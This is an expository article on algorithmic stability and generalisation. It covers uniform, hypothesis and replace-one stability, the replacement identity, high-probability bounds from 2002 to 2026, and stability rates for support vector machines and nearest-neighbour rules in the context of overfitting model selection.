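# Algorithmic stability and generalisation: why support vector machines and nearest neighbours resist overfitting in model selection and neural networks may not

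## What is a stable learning algorithm, and what does it mean to overfit model selection?

A learning algorithm is stable if changing one of its training examples barely changes its predictions. Statisticians began to study algorithmic stability in the 1970s, and it has since become one of the main ways to prove that an algorithm that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Stability may also matter for choosing between several trained models. Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor (2018) reported in *Train on Validation* that two classical methods, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules, could train on the examples meant for choosing between models without spoiling the choice, while a deep neural network could do so only up to a limit. They connected the result to stability.

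### The learning setting

An example z = (x, y) pairs an input x, such as an image, with a label y, such as the name of the object in it. The standard theory assumes that examples come independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. A learning algorithm, or learner, A takes a training set S of n examples z₁, …, zₙ and returns a predictor A(S). The loss ℓ(A(S), z) measures how badly the predictor does on z. In classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

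The risk R(A(S)) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, we can compute only the training error, which is the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training examples and 10% of fresh ones has a gap of 0.08. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses "generalisation error" to mean the risk, whereas *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) uses it to mean the gap.

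The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) stores the training set without fitting anything to it. It gives a new input the most common label among the k stored inputs closest to it.

A support vector machine (SVM) computes a real-valued score f(x) and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign. Training selects the f that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the average penalty for training examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. The second is the regularisation strength λ times the squared norm of f, a measure of how sharply f can vary. A larger λ limits how far f can bend to fit any single example.

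A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps meant to lower the training loss. The weights usually start at random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A low training error may be uninformative about a model's risk. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, point out that the single-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error whatever its risk, as long as no two inputs coincide, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. This is an extreme case of overfitting in the familiar sense, where a model fits its training examples more closely than the underlying pattern warrants.

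The same fact makes training error useless for choosing k, because k = 1 would always give the lowest error. But k still has to be chosen, as does λ for an SVM or the number of layers in a network. Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2010) note that researchers often split learning into fitting parameters to training data and then selecting the best model. The settings left to the selection step are called hyperparameters.

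Practitioners therefore divide their data. They train each candidate on the training set, compare the candidates by their average loss on a validation set of m other examples, and keep the one with the lowest loss. They don't use a third portion, the test set, until the choice is final. They need it because the winner's validation loss makes it look better than it is, since it was chosen partly for its luck on those m examples. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation instead of a fixed split, so that each part of the data is used once for validation while the rest is used for training.

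A user overfits model selection by choosing a model because it suits the particular validation examples when another candidate has lower risk. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this effect on artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each and trained a kernel ridge regression classifier, a close relative of the SVM that uses a squared loss. An optimiser then adjusted the hyperparameters to reduce the cross-validation error. Averaged over the data sets, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose as the optimiser fitted the hyperparameters to chance features of the sample. The curves resemble those of a model trained for too long, although here the overfitting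 came from tuning the hyperparameters.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term "overtuning" for one form of this. It occurs when a hyperparameter search ends with a configuration that has higher test error than an earlier one that was the best so far on validation data. In the paper's experiments, overtuning was common, usually mild and occasionally severe.

Overfitting the training set and overfitting model selection can occur separately. A single-nearest-neighbour rule memorises its training set, but a user who compares it with one other model on 10,000 validation examples is unlikely to choose badly. The risk of a bad choice is large when a user compares thousands of heavily regularised models on 50 validation examples.

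### Sensitivity to one example

A simple stable learner returns the mean of n numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing one number changes their sum by at most 1, so it changes the mean by at most 1/n. Removing a number also changes the mean by at most 1/n. If the loss at a point z is the distance from the mean to z, then the loss at every z also changes by at most 1/n, regardless of what the numbers are and which one is replaced or removed.

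Interest in this kind of sensitivity grew out of the practical problem of estimating the risk of a nearest-neighbour rule without spare data. One answer is the leave-one-out error, which older papers call the deleted estimate. It is computed by removing each training example in turn, training on the other n − 1, testing on the removed example, and averaging the losses. Because this estimate evaluates predictors trained on n − 1 examples, it is informative about the predictor trained on all n only if one example makes little difference. Rogers and Wagner (1978) proved in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* that for any rule that depends only on the k nearest examples, the mean squared difference between this estimate and the risk is at most A/n, where A depends only on k and the number of classes. A year later, Devroye and Wagner showed that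 the probability of a large discrepancy falls exponentially with n.

The dominant theory of the time could not have produced these results, because it bounds the gap through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is infinite for nearest-neighbour rules. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Stability concerns how a learner's choice of predictor changes when the data change, regardless of how many predictors are available. In *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (1997), Kearns and Ron named the older idea hypothesis stability and introduced a weaker notion, error stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff then added uniform stability, the strictest of these notions, and proved that SVMs and several other regularised methods have it.

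### Five definitions

S∖i is the training set without its i-th example, and Sⁱ is the training set with that example replaced by a new one. E is an average over random draws. Each definition below sets an upper limit β on some change in loss.

| Notion | Condition | Holds in the worst case over | Averages over | Point where the loss is taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ∣ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)∣ ≤ β | training set, removed example, test point | nothing | any z |
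| Hypothesis | E ∣ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)∣ ≤ β | position i | training set, test point | a fresh z |
| Pointwise hypothesis | E ∣ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)∣ ≤ β | position i | training set | the removed example zᵢ |
| Error | ∣R(A(S)) − R(A(S∖i))∣ ≤ β | training set, removed example | test point, before taking the absolute value | a fresh z, through the risk |
| On-average replace-one | ∣E [ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]∣ ≤ β | nothing | training set, replacement, position i | the replaced example zᵢ |

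The first four follow Bousquet and Elisseeff. On-average replace-one stability comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010). *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* proves that it is equivalent to a small expected generalisation gap. Tennenholtz and colleagues use a stricter version with the absolute value inside the average, so that increases and decreases in loss cannot cancel.

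A toy learner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take from Kutin and Niyogi shows how much the five can differ. Each example is a zero or a one. The learner predicts whichever value is more common in its training set, and the loss is 1 if a fresh value differs from the prediction. Suppose that ties go to 1, the values come from a fair coin, and n = 100.

Uniform stability has its worst possible value, β = 1. A training set of 50 ones and 50 zeros yields the prediction 1, and removing a single one changes the prediction to 0, which changes the loss at every point by 1. More data do not help, because such finely balanced training sets exist at every size. But they are rare, so removing an example flips the prediction with a probability of only about 0.04, which is the value of β for both hypothesis and pointwise hypothesis stability. For error stability, β is 0, because both predictions have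 a risk of one half against a fair coin. On-average replace-one stability is again about 0.04, which matches the gap between the majority vote's average training error of about 0.46 and its risk of 0.5.

### Which notion implies which

Uniform stability implies all the other forms of stability, because its bound holds for every training set and every point, and so for any average over them. Replacing a point amounts to removing it and adding another, so a uniform bound of β for removal gives a bound of 2β for replacement.

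Uniform stability is such a strong condition that it suits classifiers that output only labels poorly. Under the 0–1 loss, any change in loss is a change of 1, so a β below 1 means the loss cannot change. Since any training set can be turned into any other by replacing examples one at a time, the learner must return the same predictor for all of them, as Kutin and Niyogi observe. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by measuring stability on a real-valued score whose sign gives the label, such as the one an SVM computes.

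Hypothesis stability does not imply pointwise hypothesis stability, as the single-nearest-neighbour rule shows. Removing one example affects the prediction at a fresh point only if that example was the point's nearest neighbour, which happens with probability 1/n. At the removed example itself, the loss was zero before removal, but the prediction now comes from the nearest remaining neighbour. If each label is a fair coin flip, that prediction is wrong half the time, so β stays at one half however large n grows. A learner's predictions at new points can therefore be very stable even when its loss on each training example depends heavily on having that example in the training set. On-average replace-one stability accounts for this dependence, and its β is at most the sum of the bounds for hypothesis and pointwise hypothesis stability.

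Error stability is weaker than hypothesis stability because it requires only the predictor's risk to be stable, not the predictor itself. Kearns and Ron introduced it because a learner that minimises training error may switch between two very different predictors of nearly equal risk when it receives one more example. They also wrote that for backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients that train a neural network, it was far from obvious that anyone could prove anything useful about hypothesis stability.

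But a steady risk does not guarantee a small gap. In a limiting case of an example by Kutin and Niyogi, a learner returns the stored label on each training input and +1 everywhere else. If inputs come from a continuous distribution, a fresh input almost never matches a stored one, so the risk equals the share of −1 labels whatever the training set, and error stability holds with β = 0. The training error is also 0, so if 30% of labels are −1, the gap stays at 0.3 however large the training set grows.

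Bousquet and Elisseeff state that hypothesis stability implies error stability. Under their definitions, this is true only on average over training sets, because error stability must hold for every training set and hypothesis stability need not. The majority vote is a counterexample if the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9. An evenly split sample of 100 tosses then almost never occurs, so hypothesis stability is excellent. But removing a single 1 from such a sample raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.9.

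Definitions of stability based on removing an example also differ from those based on replacing one when the effect is averaged. If a learner ignores its data and returns one fixed predictor when n is even and another when n is odd, replacing an example never has any effect, but removing one always switches the predictor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the two families of definitions are in general incomparable, and warn that slight changes of wording can radically alter how a definition behaves. The same name can also refer to different definitions. Kearns and Ron define hypothesis stability as a bound that holds with high probability, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff use an expectation. Kutin and Niyogi show which of twelve variants of stability imply which others.

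### Stability as a rate

The limit β depends on the size n of the training set, so describing how fast β(n) falls as n grows is more informative than calling a learner stable or unstable.

The learners above show the three typical ways stability changes with the number of examples, n. For the sample mean, uniform β(n) is 1/n, so it falls from 0.01 with 100 examples to 0.0001 with 10,000. For the majority vote on a fair coin, hypothesis stability falls in proportion to 1/√n, from about 0.04 with 100 examples to 0.004 with 10,000. Halving β requires twice the data at the rate 1/n and four times the data at the rate 1/√n. For the single-nearest-neighbour rule on random labels, pointwise hypothesis stability stays constant however much data there is.

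Bousquet and Elisseeff call a learner "stable" only if its β(n) falls as 1/n, because their uniform stability bound on the generalisation gap shrinks with more data only if β(n) falls faster than 1/√n. The rate depends on the notion of stability and the loss. For example, the majority vote has a β(n) that is constant under uniform stability but falls as 1/√n under hypothesis stability.

A learner can have a good rate and still learn nothing. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same predictor has β(n) = 0. The constant in front of the rate also matters. A learner with β(n) = 1000/n has a better rate than one with β(n) = 1/√n, but its β is smaller only when the training set has more than a million examples.

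## Why does stability imply generalisation?

On average, a predictor can have a lower loss on its training examples than on fresh ones only if training on an example lowers the loss at that example. Stability limits the size of this effect. A short proof based on this idea gives an exact equation for the expected generalisation gap. Bounding the gap for a single training set is harder, and the best possible bound dates only from 2026.

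### The replacement identity

The proof compares the loss on an example when it is in the training set with the loss when it is not. We draw n + 1 examples independently from the same distribution. The training set S consists of z₁, …, zₙ, and z′ is the remaining example.

1. Train on S and test on z′. Since z′ played no part in training, its expected loss is the expected risk: E ℓ(A(S), z′) = E R(A(S)).
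2. Swap the names of zᵢ and z′. The n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that renaming them changes no expected value, because all of them are independent draws from one distribution. After the swap, the training set is Sⁱ, which has z′ in place of zᵢ, and the test point is zᵢ. So E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) = E R(A(S)).
3. By definition, the expected training error is the average over i of E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).
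4. Subtract the expected training error from the expected risk:

E[risk − training error] = average over i of E[ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]

The left side is the expected generalisation gap. The right side is the expected change in loss at a training example when a fresh one replaces it, which on-average replace-one stability limits. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity for learners whose output does not depend on the order of their examples. For these learners, every position i gives the same value, so one position is enough.

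This equation also holds for learners that overfit badly. For example, both sides equal one half for the single-nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels. For a learner with uniform stability β, replacing an example changes the loss at any point by at most 2β, so the expected gap is also at most 2β.

The same renaming works for the leave-one-out error. Its expected value is the expected risk of a predictor trained on n − 1 examples, so it differs from the expected risk of A(S) only by the average change in loss at a fresh point when one example is removed. Hypothesis stability limits this average change. For the single-nearest-neighbour rule it is at most 1/n, so the leave-one-out error is within 1/n of the expected risk on average.

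### Why the size of the class does not matter

The proof involves only two predictors, A(S) and A(Sⁱ). It makes no difference how many others the learner could have returned.

A bound based on the VC dimension, by contrast, requires the training error to be close to the risk for every predictor in the class at once, since the learner might return any of them. A more varied class is more likely to contain a predictor that has a low training error by luck, so the bound grows with the variety of the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to avoid this requirement because a learner may never explore most of its class, and the size of the class may be hard to assess.

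The difference between the two approaches can be large. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point to convex learning problems with d parameters in which some learners that minimise training error generalise √d times worse than stochastic gradient descent. Any bound that covers all minimisers of training error must allow for the worst of them. With a million parameters, such a bound would be about 1,000 times too large for stochastic gradient descent.

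Stability has the drawback of being specific to one learner. Calculating the VC dimension of a hypothesis class once covers every learner that chooses from that class, whereas a stability proof for one training procedure may fail after a small change to the procedure.

### From the average to a single training set

A small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap on the one training set a user has. If the gap were 0.31 on half of all training sets and −0.29 on the other half, the expected gap would be 0.01. Markov's inequality is the usual tool for showing that a quantity rarely exceeds its mean by much, but it applies only to quantities that are never negative, and the gap can be negative.

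Model selection makes the problem worse. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, note that users typically tune several hyperparameters and keep the result with the best empirical error, so they need a guarantee that holds across many runs. Suppose a user compares 100 candidates and wants all 100 bounds to hold with probability 95%. Each bound can then fail with probability δ = 0.0005, since the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.05. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes a bound that grows as √(1/δ) ten times larger, but one that grows as √ln(1/δ) only 1.6 times larger.

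Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained the slower growth from McDiarmid's inequality, a 1989 result about quantities that depend on many independent inputs. If changing any single input changes the quantity by at most c, the quantity is unlikely to be far from its mean, because a large deviation would need many independent inputs to shift it in the same direction. With n inputs, the quantity could move by cn, but typical deviations are only of order c√n. The probability that it exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) is at most δ.

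In this case the inputs are the n training examples and the quantity is the generalisation gap. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and replace one example:

- The risk changes by at most 2β, because the loss at every point does.
- The training error changes by at most 2β + M/n. The losses at the other n − 1 examples each change by at most 2β. The loss at the replaced position can change by as much as M, but it counts for only 1/n of the average.

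The gap therefore changes by at most c = 4β + M/n. Putting this c into McDiarmid's inequality and adding the limit of 2β on the expected gap gives the 2002 bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The part with M reflects ordinary sampling error, which would remain even for a fixed predictor that ignored the data, and it shrinks as 1/√n. The part with 4nβ equals 4β√(n ln(1/δ)/2), so it is larger than β by a factor of order √n. If β is of order 1/n, this part also shrinks as 1/√n, and so does the whole bound. But if β = 1/√n, the factors of √n cancel, and at δ = 0.05 this part equals 4.9 for every n, although the expected gap still tends to zero.

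McDiarmid's inequality also requires the limit c to hold for every training set, which excludes the majority vote and most other learners that output only labels. Kutin and Niyogi used an extended version that allows exceptions if their probability falls exponentially with n. This version covers the majority vote on a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, because evenly split samples are exponentially rare. For learners with only hypothesis or pointwise hypothesis stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff instead bounded the average squared gap, which gives bounds that grow as √(1/δ).

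### The bound for a support vector machine

An SVM compares inputs through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel never exceeds 1, the SVM has uniform stability β = 1/(2λn), as the next section shows. The loss here is a clipped version of the SVM's own penalty. It is 1 when the score has the wrong sign, 0 when the sign is right and the score's size is at least 1, and it falls linearly in between. So M = 1, and the share of misclassified inputs is at most the risk under this loss.

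If n = 10,000 examples, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then β = 1/(2 × 0.01 × 10,000) = 0.005, and the expected gap is at most 0.01. In the high-probability bound, 4nβ + M is 201 and the square root is 0.0122, so their product is about 2.5. This bound is uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 1.

More data eventually solve the problem, because 4nβ stays at 200 while the square root shrinks. This term falls below 1 at about 60,000 examples and reaches 0.1 at about six million. Raising λ to 1 would reduce it to 0.04 with the original 10,000 examples, but regularisation this strong usually raises the training error.

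### Sharper bounds

For this SVM, the 2002 bound is about 250 times larger than the limit on the expected gap. For years nobody knew whether stable learners could have gaps that large on some training sets or whether the bound was loose. The question mattered most for β of order 1/√n, where the 2002 bound does not shrink as n grows. In many convex learning problems, the regularisation that gives the lowest risk leads to this rate.

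Later papers measure uniform stability by replacing a training example, and we write γ for that version. Since γ is at most 2β, it is at most 0.01 for the SVM above.

Feldman and Vondrak made the first improvement in 2018, with a bound of order √((γ + 1/n) ln(1/δ)). In their proof, they consider running the learner on many independent training sets, then picking a run with nearly the largest gap. They use a randomised rule from differential privacy, a field that limits how much one person's data can affect an output. This rule keeps the whole procedure stable, so the expected gap of the chosen run is small. Since that gap is nearly the largest of many, large gaps must be rare. They also proved that the average squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n for losses between 0 and 1. The earlier bound on that average was proportional to γ, which is much larger than γ² when γ is small.

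A year later, Feldman and Vondrák reduced the high-probability bound to a constant times

γ ln(n) ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

One of their ideas is to bound the gap for n examples through the gap for a smaller number n′. For n′ examples, the 2002 argument gives a bound of order γ√n′ + 1/√n′, which is smallest at n′ = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. This step alone recovers the rate from 2018. The full proof combines it with a step that narrows the range of the losses, and repeats both about ln n times. When γ is of order 1/√n, the resulting bound is as small as the sampling error of a fixed predictor, up to logarithmic factors. This bound also confirmed a conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that regularised convex learning achieves its optimal rate with high probability as well as on average.

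Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof, reduced the stability term to γ ln(n) ln(1/δ), and explained where the 2002 argument loses a factor of √n. They write n times the gap, up to an error of 2γn, as a sum of n terms g₁, …, gₙ. To define gᵢ, they take the predictor trained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, subtract its loss at zᵢ from its risk, and average the difference over the fresh example. For any fixed values of the other examples, gᵢ averages to zero over the draw of zᵢ.

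These terms are almost uncorrelated. Because gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ and gⱼ over zⱼ, the expected product of gᵢ and gⱼ depends only on how much gᵢ changes when a fresh example replaces zⱼ, and how much gⱼ changes when one replaces zᵢ. Each change is at most 2γ, so the expected product is at most 4γ². Squaring the sum gives fewer than n² products of different terms, each with an expected value of at most 4γ², and n squares of at most M². The typical size of the sum is therefore at most 2γn + M√n. After division by n, the stability part is of order γ, without the extra √n. The 2002 argument does not use the weak correlation, so it would give the same bound even if, apart from sampling error, all n terms were copies of a single random variable.

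The 2019 paper left open whether the remaining factor of ln n was necessary. It also showed that sums with these properties can be almost as large as its bound allows, but it left open whether any stable learner produces such a sum.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, answered both questions. They removed the factor of ln n, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most a constant times

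γ ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n)

The 2019 proof grouped the examples into blocks of doubling size and added up the contributions from about log₂ n levels, which produced the logarithm. The new proof treats all pairs of examples together. It works in a Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, so it also covers the gap between training and population gradients. The full version of the bound replaces M in the main sampling term with the standard deviation of the loss, which is small when the risk is small.

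Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also constructed a stable learner whose gap matches the bound up to a constant. Each example has very many binary features, each present with probability one half. The learner counts how many training examples have each feature. If a feature happens to occur in more than three quarters of them, the learner lowers its loss on all inputs with that feature. This lowers the loss on more than three quarters of the training set but on only half of the population, which creates the gap. The reduction grows by at most γ/2 with each additional example, which keeps the learner stable. For every p ≥ 1, with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, the gap is at least 1/256 of the smaller of M and γp + M√(p/n). A substantially better bound for a particular learner must therefore use more than its uniform stability and the range of its loss.

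These results concern rates, and their constants are large. The table applies the bounds that have explicit constants to the SVM with λ = 0.01. The rows for squared gaps use Chebyshev's inequality to turn a bound on the average squared gap into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

| Bound on the gap | n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
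| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, high probability | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, squared gap | 0.19 | 0.007 | 1.5 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026, high probability | 4.2 | 0.044 | 0.14 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026, squared gap | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.74 |

With 10,000 examples, only the bounds on the squared gap are informative, and the high-probability bound with the best rate is the largest. It becomes smaller than the 2002 bound at about 30,000 examples. With a million examples at 95% confidence, the bounds on the squared gap are still the smallest. But a user who compared 50,000 configurations and wanted 95% confidence in all of them would need δ = 0.000001 for each, and at that δ the 2026 high-probability bound is clearly the best.

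### Is stability necessary for learning?

The replacement identity also gives one converse. It shows that the expected gap equals on-average replace-one stability, so a learner with a small expected gap must be stable in this sense. Whether a learner must be stable to reach a low risk is a separate question, and most answers concern empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner returns a predictor with the lowest training error in a fixed class.

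Kutin and Niyogi give an especially simple argument for problems without noise, where some predictor in the class labels every example correctly. Empirical risk minimisation then always reaches zero training error. If a fresh example u replaces one in the training set, the new predictor has zero loss at u, so the loss there changes exactly when the original predictor was wrong. The probability of this change therefore equals the expected risk, and one falls to zero exactly when the other does.

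They also connect this result to the older theory. A class has finite VC dimension if and only if empirical risk minimisation over it is stable in this sense, at an exponential rate that holds for every input distribution and every correct labelling rule in the class. The size of the class therefore matters when the guarantee must cover every such problem, although the proof for a single learner and distribution doesn't use it.

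With noisy labels the two quantities are no longer equal, but a similar equivalence holds. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) proved that a form of leave-one-out stability is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent, meaning that the risk of the function it selects approaches the lowest risk in the class as n grows. They present stability as a statistical version of well-posedness, the requirement in applied mathematics that a small change in the data should cause only a small change in the solution.

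That work dealt with supervised classification and regression, where empirical risk minimisation succeeds whenever any learner can. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, extended the equivalence to a broader family of problems, some of which can be learned, but not by empirical risk minimisation. In some of these problems the training error is never close to the risk for all predictors at once, so class-based bounds fail, but stability still distinguishes learnable problems from unlearnable ones.

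Under this equivalence, every learnable problem has some stable learner, but a successful learner need not be stable itself. Suppose that 10% of labels are random errors and that a learner has found the best possible predictor, with a risk of 0.1. Then modify the learner to return the stored label on every training input, as in the example from Kutin and Niyogi. With continuous inputs, the risk stays at 0.1, the lowest possible, but the training error drops to zero. By the replacement identity, on-average replace-one stability therefore stays at 0.1 however large n becomes. The learner is unstable only at the points it has memorised.

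Stability also does not guarantee a low risk, because it limits only the gap between training error and risk, not the training error itself. A constant predictor has β = 0 and an expected gap of zero, even if its risk is high.

An SVM approaches this extreme as λ grows. The total penalty after training is at most 1, its value when every score is zero, so λ times the squared norm of f is also at most 1. With λ = 100 and a kernel that never exceeds 1, every score lies between -0.1 and 0.1. The clipped loss is then at least 0.9 at every point, even where the score has the right sign. For 10,000 examples, β is 0.0000005 and the 2002 bound limits the gap to about 0.012, but the resulting bound on the risk is still above 0.9.

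## How stable are SVMs and nearest neighbours, and at what rate?

SVMs and k-NN can both have a stability rate of 1/n, but under different notions of stability. An SVM with a fixed λ has uniform stability of order 1/(λn), a bound that holds at every point, including the training examples. For k-NN, removing one example changes the prediction at a new point with probability at most k/n, but the loss at a training example can depend heavily on whether that example is in the training set.

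### The rate for support vector machines

Bousquet and Elisseeff derive the SVM's rate from its penalty on the squared norm. Their proof covers any learner that minimises

F(g) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(g, zⱼ) + λ‖g‖²

over the functions g that a kernel defines. The loss must be convex in the score, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The result depends on two constants:

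- σ is the steepest slope of the loss, so a change in the score changes the loss by at most σ times as much. The SVM's own penalty, called the hinge loss, is 1 − yf(x) when this is positive and 0 otherwise, so σ = 1.
- κ is the largest score that a function of norm 1 can have at any input. Its square is the largest kernel value between an input and itself, so κ is at most 1 if the kernel never exceeds 1.

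Let f minimise F, and let f′ minimise F′, which is F without the loss at zᵢ. Let D be the distance ‖f′ − f‖.

1. The average loss is convex, and the squared norm curves upwards equally in every direction. Moving a distance D from the minimiser therefore raises the objective by at least λD². So F(f′) − F(f) ≥ λD², and likewise F′(f) − F′(f′) ≥ λD².
2. Add the two inequalities. Everything that F and F′ share cancels, which leaves [ℓ(f′, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)]/n ≥ 2λD².
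3. The scores of f and f′ at xᵢ differ by at most κD, so their losses there differ by at most σκD. Hence 2λD² ≤ σκD/n, and D ≤ κσ/(2λn).
4. At any other point the scores also differ by at most κD, so the loss changes by at most σκD. This gives β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

Removing an example changes the slope of the objective by an amount of order 1/n, and the curvature λ determines how far the minimum moves. The new objective, F′, still divides the summed losses by n, although only n − 1 examples remain. Minimising F′ is therefore equivalent to retraining on n − 1 examples with λ larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), a negligible difference for large n.

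A toy case shows that the limit can be exact. If all inputs are identical and the kernel value is 1, the SVM learns a single score w, which is the mean label divided by 2λ, cut off at −1 and 1. Unless the cut-off applies, removing one example changes w by exactly 1/(2λn). If λ is below 1/(2n), the cut-off applies whenever the labels are not evenly split, so the SVM becomes a majority vote, which has the worst possible uniform stability at every n.

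The proof leaves out the bias term, a constant b that the standard SVM adds to every score. The SVM does not penalise b, so the objective has no guaranteed curvature in b. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result extends to b. It does not in the toy case, where the SVM can set f to zero and b to the majority label, however large λ is. If the labels are almost evenly split, replacing one example can move every score from 1 to −1. Such an even split is rare in a large random sample, so an SVM with a bias term may still be stable on average.

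The same argument covers other learners. SVM regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance, also has σ = 1 and therefore the same β. For ridge regression, which uses the squared loss, Bousquet and Elisseeff give β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn) when the labels lie between 0 and B. They take σ = 2B, which is valid only if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, but their own limit on the norm allows predictions as large as κB/√λ. With κ = B = 1 and λ = 0.01, predictions could reach 10, so σ could be 22 instead of 2. That would make the limit on β 121 times larger, though it would still shrink as 1/n.

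The penalty can also be something other than a squared norm. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider learners that mix many base predictors and use relative entropy to penalise mixture weights that differ from a fixed starting choice. If no base predictor's loss exceeds M, these learners have β ≤ M²/(λn).

### What happens when λ shrinks

The rate is 1/n only if λ stays fixed as the sample grows. Users often choose a smaller λ when they have more data, because a large sample can support a more detailed fit. The table gives the limit for an SVM with κ = 1.

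| λ | Limit on β(n) | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50/n | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1/√n | 1/(2√n) | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1/n | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If λ falls faster than 1/n, the limit grows with n and soon exceeds 1. The clipped loss cannot change by more than 1, so the limit then guarantees nothing.

The 2002 generalisation bound is useful only if λ stays well above 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff knew of no theoretical result that guaranteed this, and expected it to depend on the noise in the data. Later, sharper bounds need only that λ falls more slowly than 1/n.

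Many SVM programs take a constant C instead of λ and minimise half the squared norm plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. Dividing this objective by Cn shows that λ = 1/(2Cn), so for κ = 1 the limit on β is C. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when C is 1, a common default, and adding data does not help unless C also falls.

### Nearest neighbours at fresh points

A k-NN rule is stable because each training example affects only nearby predictions. It has no objective function whose curvature could provide stability. Removing an example can change the prediction at a fresh input only if that example is one of the input's k nearest neighbours. The n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each has probability k/n of being among those neighbours. Hypothesis stability under the 0–1 loss is therefore at most k/n, for any distribution and any number of input dimensions.

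Removing one of the k neighbours usually leaves the prediction unchanged. The next nearest example takes its place, and the majority changes only if the vote was close and the replacement has the opposite label. Devroye and Wagner used the rarity of close votes to prove a limit of (4/n)√(k/2π), which is smaller than k/n when k is at least 3. For n = 50,000 and k = 5, k/n is 0.0001 and the sharper limit is about 0.00007. With the same amount of data, an SVM would need λ = 0.1 to have a limit of 0.0001, although its guarantee would hold at every point.

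Labels assigned by coin flip show roughly how loose these limits are. With k = 5, the vote splits three to two with probability 0.625. The removed neighbour then belongs to the majority with probability 0.6, and its replacement votes with the minority with probability 0.5. Removing a neighbour therefore changes the prediction 18.75% of the time, which makes β about 0.00002. For larger odd k, β is close to √(k/2π)/n, which grows with √k as Devroye and Wagner's limit does, but is a quarter of the size.

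This growth seems to contradict the usual reason for raising k, which is to make the vote more robust to noise, and Bousquet and Elisseeff call it somewhat counter-intuitive. With a larger k, each example has less weight in each vote but counts in more votes. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that Devroye and Wagner's exponential bounds for the leave-one-out error do not depend on k.

Under the 0–1 loss, k-NN has uniform stability β = 1 for every n, the largest possible value, as does any classifier that outputs only labels and does not ignore its data. If the rule instead returns the share of neighbours labelled 1, removing an example replaces at most one of the k votes, so the share changes by at most 1/k, although Bousquet and Elisseeff describe uniform stability as trivial even for a real-valued vote under the absolute error. For k = 5 this bound is 0.2 whatever n is, but if k grows as √n,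 the bound falls as 1/√n, the same rate as for an SVM with λ = 1/√n.

### Nearest neighbours at their own training points

The single-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its risk. Its on-average replace-one stability also equals its risk, by the replacement identity, and so cannot fall to zero if the labels are noisy.

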